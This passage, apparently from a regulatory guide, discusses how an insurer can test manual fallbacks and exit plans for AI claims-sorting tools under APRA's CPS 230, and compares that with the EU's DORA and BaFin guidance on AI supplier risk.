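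The insurer cannot use either study to estimate how much skill its own staff have lost, because sorting claims is quite different from searching for growths in the bowel. It could measure this by having each employee sort 40 claims a month without the AI, then comparing their speed and accuracy with earlier results. The Polish doctors' skills declined even though they regularly worked without AI, so the insurer should tell staff what they missed and not assume that practice alone is enough.

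Slower work would hurt a well-staffed fallback most. If each employee handled 30 claims a day instead of 40, a team of thirty would reach the two-day limit after 3.6 days instead of five, while a team of ten would reach it after 2.4 days instead of 2.5. Sorting errors could be worse for customers with either team, because a badly sorted claim no longer looks like part of the backlog.

CPS 230's annual exercise is a good opportunity to test all this together. The insurer could have the team sort claims by hand for a day while the AI runs in the background, its output hidden from the team, so that someone can step in if an urgent claim is stuck. An afternoon's discussion would not show whether ten people can sort 400 claims.

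### Leaving a supplier

A fallback covers an outage of a few days. If the supplier goes out of business, triples its price or withdraws the model, the insurer needs an exit plan for permanently moving the work to another system or back to people.

Fallback plans for separate tools can fail together when the tools depend on one supplier. Suppose an insurer uses the same company's model to sort claims, detect fraud and answer customers, and the continuity plan for each task depends on the same ten experienced employees. Each plan may be adequate if only one tool fails, but if the model fails, all three teams will need those employees at once. Other insurers that use the model may also be seeking temporary staff from the same contractor. The insurer should therefore test the loss of the supplier as well as the loss of each tool.

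An exit plan also needs a realistic test. The insurer could run 500 old claims through another company's model, compare the results with what its best staff decided, and record how long the move would take. It should keep its own copies of its instructions to the model, test cases and past results, which it would need to set up a replacement. It should also check which companies the second supplier relies on. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre, so one failure could disable both.

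CPS 230 requires contracts that let the insurer end the arrangement and that give APRA access to information and premises. AI companies often sell on standard terms that a small insurer can't negotiate. In 2026, APRA relaxed some of the contract rules for certain non-traditional providers, such as central banks and clearing facilities (*Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management*, 2026). AI companies are not on the list. An insurer that can't get acceptable terms would need a specific exemption from APRA or would have to keep the product out of its critical operations.

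No single firm can deal with the failure of a supplier that most of the industry uses. Recamara (2026), in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*, reports that 80 of the top 100 service providers are outside Australia. APRA's 2027 stress test will be its first to include disruption caused by AI.

### The European version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Like CPS 230 and CPS 234, it covers technology risk, incidents, testing and suppliers but is not specifically about AI. It goes further with suppliers, because European authorities can directly oversee technology companies they designate as critical, whereas APRA mainly reaches suppliers through the firms it supervises and their contracts.

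BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, has published non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI. According to QA Financial, a trade publication, BaFin wants firms to manage AI within the same framework as any other critical technology. Senior management is accountable and must know enough to assess the risks. Firms should test AI throughout its life, including with simulated attacks, and test it more when it supports more critical work.

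APRA, by contrast, criticises firms for treating AI as "just another technology", but both supervisors apply existing rules to AI and want firms to add checks for problems that ordinary software does not have. BaFin warns, for instance, that a supplier of generative AI may change its model without announcing it.

BaFin is more specific about leaving a supplier. It wants firms to negotiate audit rights, keep a credible exit strategy and consider whether they could move their models and training data elsewhere. It also notes that connecting ordinary software to an outside AI model can turn that software into an AI system without anyone noticing. An insurer could therefore have a careful fallback for its official claims AI but none for document-reading software that began using a language model after a recent update.

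DORA covers the security and availability of technology, not when a person must review a decision about a customer. For an insurer in the EU, the AI Act and the GDPR cover human review. Both still apply during an outage, so the insurer's continuity plan should take them into account. If the insurer replaces an unavailable AI with a rule that rejects every claim above a certain amount, its decisions become more automated, and it may need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR that the original process did not need.
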